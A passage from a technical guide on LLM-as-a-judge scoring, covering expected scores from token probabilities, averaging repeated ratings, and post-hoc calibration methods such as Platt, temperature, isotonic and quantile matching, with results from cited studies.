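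Collecting more ratings for each text also helps. In simulations in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), decisions based on one person's rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of the texts. Going from one rating per text to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement. When raters had an option such as "maybe" for texts that could count as either yes or no, one rating per text worked as well as three without that option.

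If the user knows which reading is right, it is simpler to state that reading in the instructions. For example, a rule that pages about other appliances get at most a 1 resolves the ambiguity about the kettle page for both the graders and the model. If both readings are legitimate, the test set should keep the individual grades as well as their average, so that the user can distinguish a wrong score from one that matches one side of a real disagreement between graders.

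## Reading the score from token probabilities

The least demanding remedy for scores that pile up is to calculate the expected score from the token probabilities instead of using the score the model writes. This requires no graded texts or training, and often only one token of output.

### From probabilities to a score

Suppose a user wants to rate two answers from 1 to 5. The calculation has four steps:

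1. Ask for a whole number with no explanation, and get the model's probabilities for the token where the number should appear.
2. Keep only the probabilities of the permitted scores, adding together any tokens that mean the same score, such as "4" with and without a space before it.
3. Divide each probability by their total, so that they sum to 1.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results.

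| Score | First answer, step 2 | First answer, step 3 | Second answer, step 2 | Second answer, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With greedy decoding, the model would write "4" for both answers, but their expected scores are 4.25 and 3.40, respectively. On a scale from 0 to 1, these become 0.81 and 0.60, while a written 4 becomes 0.75. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep both answers based on the written scores, but only the first based on the expected scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why model judges' scores contradict their direct comparisons of the same answers.

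Without the division in step 3, the first answer would score only 3.40.

Step 1 is easy with a model on the user's own computer. The user writes the start of the reply, such as "Rating:", and reads the probabilities for the next token, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Some commercial services let the user raise the logits of chosen tokens. Raising the logits of all permitted scores by the same amount increases their total probability without changing their proportions, so the expected score stays the same.

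For free-form replies, Wang, Zhang and Choi read the score from the last token position where the valid scores together had more than half of the probability. If no position met this threshold, they recorded a 1, the lowest score. This default could create an artificial pile at the bottom of the scale, so a user who wants calibrated scores should count such replies as missing.

Some services report only the 20 most probable tokens. *MoVa* (2025), which labels texts 0 or 1 for the moral values they express, gives the written label a probability of exactly 1 if the other label isn't among those 20. The error is usually small, because a missing token can't be more probable than the twentieth. If the twentieth has a probability of 0.001, a missing "1" changes an expected score on a 1–5 scale by about 0.005 at most. But on a yes-or-no scale, every text for which one label is missing gets a score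 of exactly 0 or 1, so the scores can't rank those texts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sums the token probabilities for each verdict, as in step 2, and checks this limit separately.

### Scores longer than one token

A label such as "Somewhat Relevant" or a decimal such as 0.85 usually takes several tokens. In that case, a program can add each permitted answer to the prompt in turn and sum the log probabilities of its tokens. If $\ell_s$ is this sum for answer $s$, and $v_s$ is the answer's numerical value, then

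$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\sum_s v_s \exp(\ell_s)}{\sum_s \exp(\ell_s)}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.06, 0.18 and 0.36 to the labels "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" and "Highly Relevant". Dividing each by their total gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the labels have values of 0, 1 and 2, the expected score is 1.5.

This method takes more computation than using single-digit scores, and it works only if the user can get probabilities for text that the model didn't write.

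One early use of this method was ranking search results. Existing rankers mostly used the probability that a model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a document was relevant. In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) added intermediate labels and ranked documents by expected score. They used the model FLAN PaLM2 S to reorder the top 100 results for each query in eight collections. The table shows average NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten.

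| Permitted answers | Ranking by written answer | Ranking by expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Three relevance labels | 0.399 | 0.499 |
| Four relevance labels | 0.426 | 0.497 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 4 | 0.445 | 0.502 |

Written answers did worse because they left many documents tied. When Zhuang, Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, FLAN-UL2, it wrote the lowest label for 4,793 of 5,000 query-document pairs.

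Intermediate labels improved ranking even without averaging. With only "Relevant" and "Not Relevant", ranking by expected score reached 0.479. With three labels, ranking by the probability of the top label alone did as well as averaging, at 0.501. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues suggest that the extra labels in the prompt help the model distinguish degrees of relevance. With two labels, many documents scored close to 1 even though the 0–4 scale separated them. Adding more levels eventually stopped helping, and a 0–10 scale reached only 0.475.

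### How much averaging helps

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested expected scores on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. They used four judge models and two sets of pairs with human preferences: 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters agreed unanimously. In the simplest setting, pointwise judging, the model rates each answer separately from 1 to 9. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. These are the results on RewardBench when the judges gave no explanation:

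| Judge | Accuracy with most likely score | Accuracy with expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking ties. The most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. In those pairs, the expected score favoured the right answer 72% and 69% of the time, while a tie counts as half correct. This adds about 4 and 7 percentage points to overall accuracy, which matches the table. In the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

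When the researchers lengthened the scale to 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs. The accuracy of those scores fell to 81.7%, and that of its expected scores fell to 86.7%. On this scale, the model gave round numbers much higher probabilities than their neighbours. In one test on MT-Bench, multiples of five had an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them.

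Averaging should help most on short scales, where rounding loses the most information. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) estimates the effect of rounding for a judge with a fixed amount of noise. With continuous scores, choosing the highest-rated answer achieved 57.6% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Rounding to 20 values reduced this to 54.9%, and rounding to five reduced it to 40.8%.

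In pairwise judging, the model sees both answers at once. Averaging made less difference here for GPT-4o. Without explanations, it raised the model's accuracy at naming the better answer from 89.7% to 90.5%. Llama's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.2% with explanations. Across the pointwise and pairwise tests, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Wang, Zhang and Choi presented each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. Picking a winner in each order produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities first gives A 0.65, so A wins. When Llama could also declare a tie, averaging first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, even though they then used only the most likely verdict.

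In listwise judging, where GPT-4o ranked six or seven answers at once, averaging barely changed accuracy. When the model ranked the answers directly, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.4% on the Nectar dataset and fell from 86.8% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Squared error improved more, falling from 0.138 to 0.087 on Nectar and from 0.168 to 0.133 on MT-Bench. According to the paper's abstract, the mean consistently outperforms the most likely judgment in all settings, but for listwise judging this is true only of squared error. The Nectar result is also weaker evidence because its reference labels were GPT-4o's own pairwise judgments.

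The expected score can also be reduced by a penalty when the model assigns substantial probability to much lower scores. On RewardBench, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%. The penalty might be useful for choosing between answers, but it would make calibrated ratings too low.

### Explanations before the score

Asking for a short explanation before the score can remove most of the information that averaging uses. With scores converted to a 0–1 scale, GPT-4o's score distributions for RewardBench answers had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Llama's average fell from 0.101 to 0.060. The accuracy of Llama's expected scores dropped from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's dropped only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

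A model that explains itself could write many different explanations $r$ for the same text $x$. The overall probability of score $s$ is

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, r)$$

Once the model has written an explanation $r$, the user can read only $P(s \mid x, r)$, the distribution of scores given that explanation. Suppose half of the likely explanations lead to a score of 2 and half to a score of 4. Each run then produces a distribution concentrated on 2 or 4, although the expected score over all explanations is 3.

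Explanations still help sometimes. Prometheus 2 was right on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs when it explained its choice between two answers, but on only 33.4% when it didn't. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one prompt per setting that asked for explanations. None of their judges was trained to reason at length, so the results may not apply to newer reasoning models.

### Averaging repeated scores

If a service doesn't report token probabilities, the user can request several scores for the same text at a temperature of 1 and average them. This also works when the model explains its scores, since each run can produce a different explanation.

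A single sampled score is unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* collected ten ratings of each answer from 12 judge models, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. The average of $k$ independent scores has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's score distribution. For the second answer in the worked example, $\sigma$ is 0.92, so the standard error is 0.32 with eight scores. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 340 scores, whereas the token probabilities give the expected score in one call. Eight scores would still nearly always put the two answers in the right order, because their expected scores are 0.85 apart.

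Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this approach on 1,753 questions, each with one good answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 to 10. The good answer scored highest on 71.7% of questions with one rating per answer and on 81.5% with the average of eight, and most of the gain came from the first three ratings. Ties for first place counted as failures. They fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties, as it did with token probabilities.

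Eight ratings cost about five times as much as one because the service charged for the prompt only once. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 79.2% with eight ratings at 1.2 times the cost of a single rating from the full model. A user with a fixed budget can also vary the number of ratings per text. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) starts with the same number of ratings for every text, estimates how much each text's scores vary, and uses the remaining calls mainly on the texts whose scores vary most.

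### Ranking job candidates

The job site Indeed uses expected scores to rank candidates for recruiters. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model grades the match between a candidate and a job from 1 to 5. A program then calculates the expected score from the probabilities of the first token. Ranking by the probability of a 5 instead ordered 73.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.5% for the expected score.

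Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 20,000 graded matches raised its rank correlation with the reference grades by 34.9% over zero-shot scoring. Both versions used expected scores, so the improvement came from the training. The reference grades came largely from another language model, so this result mainly shows closer agreement with that model. A live test provides more independent evidence: the share of reviewed candidates that employers kept rose by 7.07% when a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B replaced a hand-weighted formula. But that test compared two complete scoring systems, so it doesn't show how much the expected score contributed.

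The researchers couldn't calculate expected scores for the newer GPT-5.4 because its interface didn't let them restrict the output to the five grades and read their probabilities. They used its written grades instead, and these ranked candidates slightly worse than the expected scores from zero-shot GPT-4.1-mini. They attribute this mainly to the interface, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Ranking candidates by GPT-4.1-mini's written grades as well would have shown how much the scoring method mattered.

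### When averaging is not enough

If the most likely score has probability $p$, the expected score can differ from it by at most $1-p$ times the width of the scale. With $p = 0.98$ on a 1–5 scale, the difference is at most 0.08. The expected scores may still rank texts better than the scores the model writes, but they will pile up at almost the same values. A user should therefore check $p$ on a sample of texts before adopting this method.

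Landesberg found this kind of polarisation when a model chose between answers A and B for 490 pairs. Most of the model's probabilities, which were event probabilities rather than ratings, were below 0.2 or above 0.8. In the highest group, the model gave A an average probability of 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of cases. In the lowest, it gave A an average of 0.03, but A was better in 31%. As in Cruz and colleagues' income predictions, the model did better when it wrote the probability as a number. This reduced the average gap between its probabilities and how often A was better from 0.27 to 0.12 across five groups.

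Better ranking doesn't prove better calibration, as Zhuang, Qin and colleagues warn about their own results. Wang, Zhang and Choi report lower squared errors, but these don't prove better calibration either. They measure predictions of which answer people prefer, and those predictions would stay the same if every rating were a point higher.

A model can rank candidates well but grade them inaccurately. Indeed's fine-tuned Qwen3-8B ranked candidates correctly 87.6% of the time when one had a reference grade of 5 and the other a 1, but its grades differed from the reference grades by an average of 0.94 points on the five-point scale. Finding and correcting such errors requires texts with reference grades.

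## Correcting scores with a small labelled set

A user who has some graded texts can correct a model's scores without changing the model. This method, called post-hoc calibration, fits a function $g$ to pairs of model scores and reference grades, then replaces each new score $s$ with $g(s)$. It works with both written and expected scores, and with proprietary models.

The simplest correction is a lookup table that replaces each score with the average reference grade of the texts that received it. For scorer A in the ten-text example, this changes 0 to 0.2 and 1 to 0.8, and cuts the squared error from 0.06 to 0.02. The table doesn't break ties, so the corrected scorer can keep all ten texts, the top five or none, but it can't pick out the three best texts that the reference judge would keep. The improvement would also probably be smaller on new texts, because this example fits and tests the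 correction on the same ten texts.

A lookup table needs enough graded texts at every score. If the grades at one score have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 of them has a standard error of 0.04. A five-point scale would therefore need about 125 texts, spread evenly over the scores, to reach that precision at each one. On a scale with 101 values, or with continuous expected scores, many values would have no graded texts. Other corrections estimate the missing values by assuming something about the shape of $g$.

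### Lines, curves and steps

Linear correction uses the intercept and slope of the straight line that best predicts grades from scores:

$$g(s) = a + b\,s$$

The intercept corrects a judge that scores every text too high or too low by the same amount, and the slope corrects scores that are too close together or too far apart. Scorer C, which halved each grade's distance from 0.5, needs $a = -0.5$ and $b = 2$, which reduce its squared error to 0. A line can also produce scores outside the scale. If scorer C gave a new text 0.8, the corrected score would be 1.1, and the user would have to cap it at 1. Nor can a line correct a judge that scores poor texts accurately but good ones too high.

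Platt scaling bends the line so that it stays between 0 and 1:

$$g(s) = \sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Platt scaling multiplies a score's logit by $a$ and adds $b$. It suits scores that are too extreme at both ends. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.5 doesn't change. Changing $b$ moves every score in the same direction, down if $b$ is negative and up if it is positive. The user chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy on the labelled set, which works for fractional grades as well as for yes-or-no outcomes. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so the user first has to move them slightly inside the range.

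Temperature scaling adjusts all the score-token probabilities with one number, $\tau$. The formula is the same as for temperature in sampling, but the user fits $\tau$ to graded texts. The page about coffee machines had probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45 for scores 0 to 4. With $\tau = 2$, they become 0.11, 0.11, 0.16, 0.29 and 0.33, and the expected score falls from 3.1 to 2.6. The most likely score is still 4. Because flattening the probabilities pulls the expected score towards the middle of the scale, it can't correct scores that are too harsh or too lenient throughout.

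Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower grade:

$$\min_g \sum_i \big(y_i - g(s_i)\big)^2 \quad \text{with } g(s) \le g(t) \text{ whenever } s \le t$$

Suppose equal numbers of texts have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their average grades are 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The averages for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and assigns 0.45 to both. It can follow almost any rising curve, but each merge creates a new tie.

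*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that isotonic regression also makes the average corrected score equal the average grade of the labelled texts. This can make a correction look better than it is. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three model judges scored diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. The researchers used 330 panel evaluations to fit a separate isotonic regression for each judge and each type of score. The average gap disappeared, but because the method guarantees this, it doesn't show whether individual scores became more accurate. The range of scores also shrank, because the correction raised the scores while the maximum stayed at 5.

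| Correction | Error it can repair | Labels to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uniform harshness or leniency, or too narrow or wide a spread | About 100 |
| Platt | Scores too extreme or too cautious at both ends, with an overall shift | About 100 |
| Temperature | Token probabilities too concentrated or too spread out | 50 to 100 |
| Isotonic | Any error that leaves the order of texts intact | 200 or more, with about 25 near each common score |

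These label counts are rules of thumb, not experimentally established limits. None of the four corrections can separate texts with tied scores or fix the order of wrongly ranked texts, so it usually makes sense to correct the expected score, which has fewer ties than the written score.

### How many labels are enough

With few labels, chance determines much of the correction. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and grades typically differ from the best-fit line by 0.2. With 40 labels, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.11, so a true slope of 1 could come out as 0.8 or 1.2. With 100 labels, the standard error falls to 0.07. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, the benefit of a linear correction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the items were more useful as examples in the prompt.

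Under easier conditions, 30 labels can be enough. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the votes of 38 to 174 judges on which of two answers was better, then corrected the resulting probability with beta calibration:

$$g(p) = \sigma\big(a\ln p + b\ln(1-p) + c\big)$$

Setting $b = -a$ gives Platt scaling, while fitting $a$ and $b$ separately allows a different correction near 0 than near 1. The error dropped sharply at about 30 labels, and a penalty for moving far from the original probabilities helped keep the fit stable. But these panels were almost always right after correction, so their votes contained far more information than a single model's rating. Correcting a single model's ratings will probably take more labels.

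The best evidence on correcting ratings comes from Subasic and colleagues, who tried 17 corrections with four main judge models on five datasets, all with five-point scales. Stopping after 200 labels gave about the same accuracy as using every available label, and stopping after 100 was about 2% worse. For methods that fit all their labels at once, ten times as many labels reduced the average error by only 4.3%.

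These label counts cover only fitting. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that choosing among judges and corrections also uses labels. Someone with 200 labels who tries eight corrections and reports the best result will overstate its accuracy, unless they hold some labels out of the selection. With so few labels, it is better to choose one or two simple corrections in advance.

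### Matching the grades or matching their distribution

Subasic and colleagues recommend quantile matching, which is none of the four corrections above. It replaces a score with the grade that has the same position in its own distribution:

$$g(s) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(s)\big)$$

$F_J(s)$ is the share of the model's scores that are at most $s$, and $F_H^{-1}$ maps that share to the grade with the same share of human grades at or below it. If 70% of the model's scores are 3 or lower and 70% of human grades are 4 or lower, a model score of 3 becomes a 4.

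The table shows medians over all combinations of dataset, model and rating criterion. The uncorrected figures are derived from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Correction | Average absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
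| Platt | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

Every correction brought individual scores closer to human grades, but isotonic regression and Platt scaling made the overall distribution less like the human one. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a calibrated but imperfect scorer's scores should be less spread out than the human grades. Platt scaling was also at a disadvantage in this test because Subasic and colleagues applied the S-shaped curve directly to the ratings instead of to their logits, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ could leave a good set of scores unchanged.

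Quantile matching doesn't aim at calibration as defined here. It would change scorer A's 0s to 0.4 and keep its 1s, so A's squared error would still be 0.06 and its calibration error 0.20. It wouldn't change scorer D, whose distribution already matches the judge's. Quantile matching is a good choice for reporting what share of answers deserve each grade. For thresholds on individual texts, a correction fitted to pairs of scores and grades is safer.

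No correction in the test improved the ranking of texts, and the median rank correlation with human grades was 0.494 before and after. Lyu and Thompson show that a correction can achieve little when the original scores contain little information. Correction largely removed the average gap between their model judges' scores and workers' ratings, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in those ratings. This means the squared error was at most 8.5% lower than if every answer had received the average rating. Noise in the workers' ratings accounts for some of the unexplained variance.

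Correction can still make a cheaper model good enough. Averaged over all the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5. But for the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the gap with GPT-5 widened from 0.08 to 0.20, perhaps partly because up to 20% of its replies caused processing errors.

### Written probabilities are not logits

Temperature scaling expects logits, but a model that writes out its probabilities gives the user numbers that already add up to 1. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, show what happens when a program puts these numbers into the softmax formula as if they were logits. With two options, written probabilities of 0 and 1 become 0.27 and 0.73, even at a temperature of 1, which should change nothing. With $K$ options, every result lies between

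$$\frac{1}{K-1+e} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e}{K-1+e}$$

so on a five-point scale, no score could have a probability above 0.40.

Fitting the temperature only partly compensates for the mistake. On film reviews, Claude 2's written probabilities were overconfident, so the temperature should have been above 1. The faulty procedure flattened them so much that the best temperature was 0.31, as though the model had been underconfident. Even at that temperature, the highest possible probability was 0.96.

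The repair is to take logarithms first. This undoes the exponential in softmax, so $\ln p_i$ recovers each logit up to a constant, and the constant cancels:

$$p_i' = \frac{\exp(\ln p_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ln p_j/\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 now leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 2 turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.67 and 0.33. The formula also rescales written probabilities that don't add up to 1. Written zeros must be replaced with a small positive value such as 0.001, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

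Wang and colleagues tested the repaired method on three classification tasks. The numbers are models' confidence in their own classifications, not ratings of other texts. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 3.7 → 3.1 | 5.2 → 1.0 | 3.4 → 1.8 |
| Emotions, 6 classes | 7.1 → 3.3 | 7.8 → 3.9 | 16.9 → 4.9 |
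| Voice commands, 60 classes | 14.5 → 7.2 | 11.1 → 7.8 | 15.3 → 10.0 |

The right temperature could be above or below 1. On film reviews, it was 1.39 for Mixtral but 0.64 for Claude 3, which had been underconfident. A lower calibration error didn't always mean better probabilities. On the emotion task, Claude 3's cross-entropy rose from 2.11 to 2.30 even though its calibration error fell. The researchers had about 2,000 to 5,000 labelled texts per task to fit one temperature, so the results don't show how well the method works with 50.

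Without further instruction, the models mostly wrote one of 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Asking Claude 3 for two decimals spread out its probabilities and gave finer control over thresholds, but calibration error after the correction was slightly higher (1.8 instead of 1.0).

### Decision models still need correcting

Decision models such as Jev return a probability for each level instead of writing text, so correcting their scores might seem unnecessary. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev's training aims to calibrate these probabilities against real outcomes.

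In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang and colleagues checked Jev's probabilities against the judgments of human assessors in search competitions from 2019 to 2021. The assessors graded passages from 0 to 3, with 2 or 3 counting as relevant. The researchers gave Jev the assessors' grade definitions and added its probabilities for grades 2 and 3, so the result is the probability that a passage is relevant, not a rating. They compared Jev with two open decision models, the language model FLAN-UL2, and three cross-encoders, which process a query and a passage together and output one relevance score.

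Every model was overconfident. Of the 2021 pairs to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. The share was 64% for FLAN-UL2 and 42% for the cross-encoder MiniLM. Jev was also the only model to return exactly 0 or 1. It did so for 1,006 of 2,786 pairs, and the assessor had decided the opposite for 158 of them. Those 158 mistakes account for 0.78 of Jev's average cross-entropy of 1.315, because Zhuang and colleagues counted a 0 as one in a million, which gave each mistake a penalty of 13.8. That penalty may be too harsh, because Jev reports only two decimals and some of its zeros may be rounded.

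The researchers then fitted Platt scaling to 2,257 pairs from 2019 and applied it unchanged to the 2021 pairs, which came from a newer collection of passages. They also applied it to four collections in other fields, including news and COVID-19 research. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | 2021, before | 2021, after | Other fields, before | Other fields, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
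| Jev | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| pplx-decider (open, 27B) | 0.192 | 0.144 | – | – |
| Clef-flash (open, 9B) | 0.202 | 0.172 | – | – |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.237 | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| MiniLM | 0.476 | 0.188 | 0.241 | 0.217 |
| bge-reranker | 0.280 | 0.177 | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| monoT5 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.204 | 0.175 |

On the 2021 pairs, the correction helped every model and roughly halved Jev's calibration error, from 0.211 to 0.100. Most models were then about equally well calibrated, and the remaining differences came mainly from discrimination. AUROC, which Platt scaling can't change, was 0.766 for MiniLM, 0.861 for Jev and 0.878 for pplx-decider.

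In the other fields, the same correction often did harm. Jev's Brier score improved on one news collection and barely on another, but got worse on COVID-19 research and on encyclopedia-style entries. Its cross-entropy still fell on all four, because the correction made its zeros and ones less extreme. The mixed results may be due to these collections counting a grade of 1 as relevant, since a correction fitted to a stricter definition would make the probabilities too low. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the texts and assessors also differed.

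The wording of the question mattered much less after the correction. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the assessors' definitions with a simple choice between two levels, Jev's Brier score rose from 0.213 to 0.322. Correcting each wording separately brought these scores down to 0.147 and 0.156. Six other wordings scored between 0.196 and 0.308 before correction, and at most 0.006 above the assessors' wording after it.

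The form of the question can change whether a model's probabilities are too low or too high. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an average probability of 0.465 for "yes" on single yes-or-no questions, where the true share was 0.518. On questions about many labels at once, most of them rare, the average was 0.209 and the true share was 0.041. A correction fitted to one form would therefore make scores from the other less accurate.

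### Deciding where to cut a list of search results

Calibrated probabilities let a search engine choose how many results to return for each query. Zhuang and colleagues aimed for the highest F1, a measure that rewards returning relevant documents and penalises both omissions and irrelevant results:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{k + R}$$

$TP$ is the number of relevant documents among the $k$ returned, and $R$ is the number of relevant documents among all the candidates. Neither is known in advance, but adding up probabilities estimates both. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the probabilities of the top $k$ documents, and $S$ the sum for all the candidates. The estimated F1 is then

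$$\hat{F}_1(k) = \frac{2\,S_k}{k + S}$$

and the engine returns the number of documents that makes it highest.

Suppose four documents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2. Returning one, two, three or four documents gives an estimated F1 of 0.60, 0.75, 0.72 or 0.67, so the engine should return two.

On the 2021 queries, Jev's corrected probabilities reached an average F1 of 0.638 with this rule. Always returning 10 documents gave 0.506, and always returning 20 gave 0.544. A fixed probability threshold chosen on the 2019 data gave 0.630, so the rule's main advantage is that it needs no threshold tuning. Choosing each cut-off using the human grades would have given 0.778.

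The Platt correction itself helped only a little. Jev's uncorrected probabilities already reached 0.618, but their overconfidence made the lists slightly too long, averaging 28.6 documents instead of 26.1.

### Adding the judge's written explanation

A correction based only on the score gives the same result for all texts with the same score, but adding other information about the text can distinguish them. In the earlier example of long and short pages that all scored 0.6, a correction that also used length could fix both errors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found that including answer length improved ranking, because model judges often favour long answers regardless of quality.

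Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, instead used the explanation that the judge writes with its score. A language model converts the explanation $e$ into a list of numbers $\phi(e)$, and a regression combines these with the score:

$$g(s, e) = c + \theta_0\, s + \theta^{\top}\phi(e)$$

Because $\theta$ contains thousands of weights, the researchers penalised large weights and set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They fitted corrections for two small judges, Prometheus 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on 859 summaries rated from 1 to 7 and 2,030 answers rated on a five-point scale.

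| Judge and texts | Squared error, before | After | Rank correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.315 | 0.292 |
| Llama, summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.212 | 0.176 |
| Prometheus, answers | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.152 | 0.244 |
| Llama, answers | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.186 | 0.243 |

For summaries, the large fall in squared error came from fixing the scale. Llama's corrected scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.225 with the human grades and a squared error of 2.70, which together imply that the grades had a variance of at most about 2.84. Giving every summary the average grade would therefore have produced an error no larger than that. By the same arithmetic, the best linear rescaling of Prometheus's original scores would have had an error of about 2.56, slightly better than the regression with explanations. For answers, the rise in rank correlation shows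 that the explanations added useful information.

The method also worked with far fewer labels. With only 86 graded summaries or 203 graded answers, its squared error was still lower than the original judge's. It is still better to fit a plain linear correction first, and to add the explanation only if it reduces the error on held-out texts. The extra step adds about 25% to the time the judge takes to write its explanation.

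### A straight line or a neural network

With more labels, a user could fit a more flexible curve. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a Bayesian linear correction with a small neural network, using 100 and then 1,500 labelled pairs. The Bayesian version starts from the assumption that the slope is probably near 1 and the intercept near 0, which steadies the fit when labels are scarce. The network is a flow model, which moves each score gradually to its corrected value:

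$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_\theta(x, t), \qquad x(0) = s, \qquad x(1) = g(s)$$

The network $f_\theta$ sets the speed and direction of movement at each point. Morandi tested both on 200 more pairs, with scores from 1 to 5. The last column uses KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

| Correction | Labels | Average absolute error | Correlation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
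| None | – | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The flow kept improving with 1,400 extra labels, but the linear correction did not. Once there are enough labels to estimate the intercept and slope, adding more can't make a straight line fit a curve.

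Morandi concludes that the linear method is better with about 100 labels. The table supports this for the shape of the distribution but not for individual scores, where the flow already had a slightly lower error. That difference is uncertain because the flow's results come from a single run.

The experiment's design also favoured the flow. Morandi created the judge's scores by distorting GPT-4's ratings, and included an S-shaped distortion because a line can't fit it. Real judges may have simpler errors, and the reference grades didn't come from people. Isotonic regression would have been a useful third method, because it can follow an S-shaped curve without a neural network. The practical lesson for most users is to plot the errors that remain after a linear correction, and to try a curve only if those errors show a clear pattern.

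### When to fit the correction again

A correction describes how one judge's scores relate to one set of grades for one kind of text. Morandi states that it holds only if the labelled texts come from the same population as the texts the user will score, and neither the model nor the reference judge changes afterwards.

The user therefore needs a new correction after changing the model version, the prompt, the scale, the way of reading the score, the reference judge or the definition of a good text. A change in the mix of texts alone can also require one. In the earlier example of a collection with fewer good pages, the right corrected score for a 1 fell from 0.9 to 0.5 although the model had not changed.

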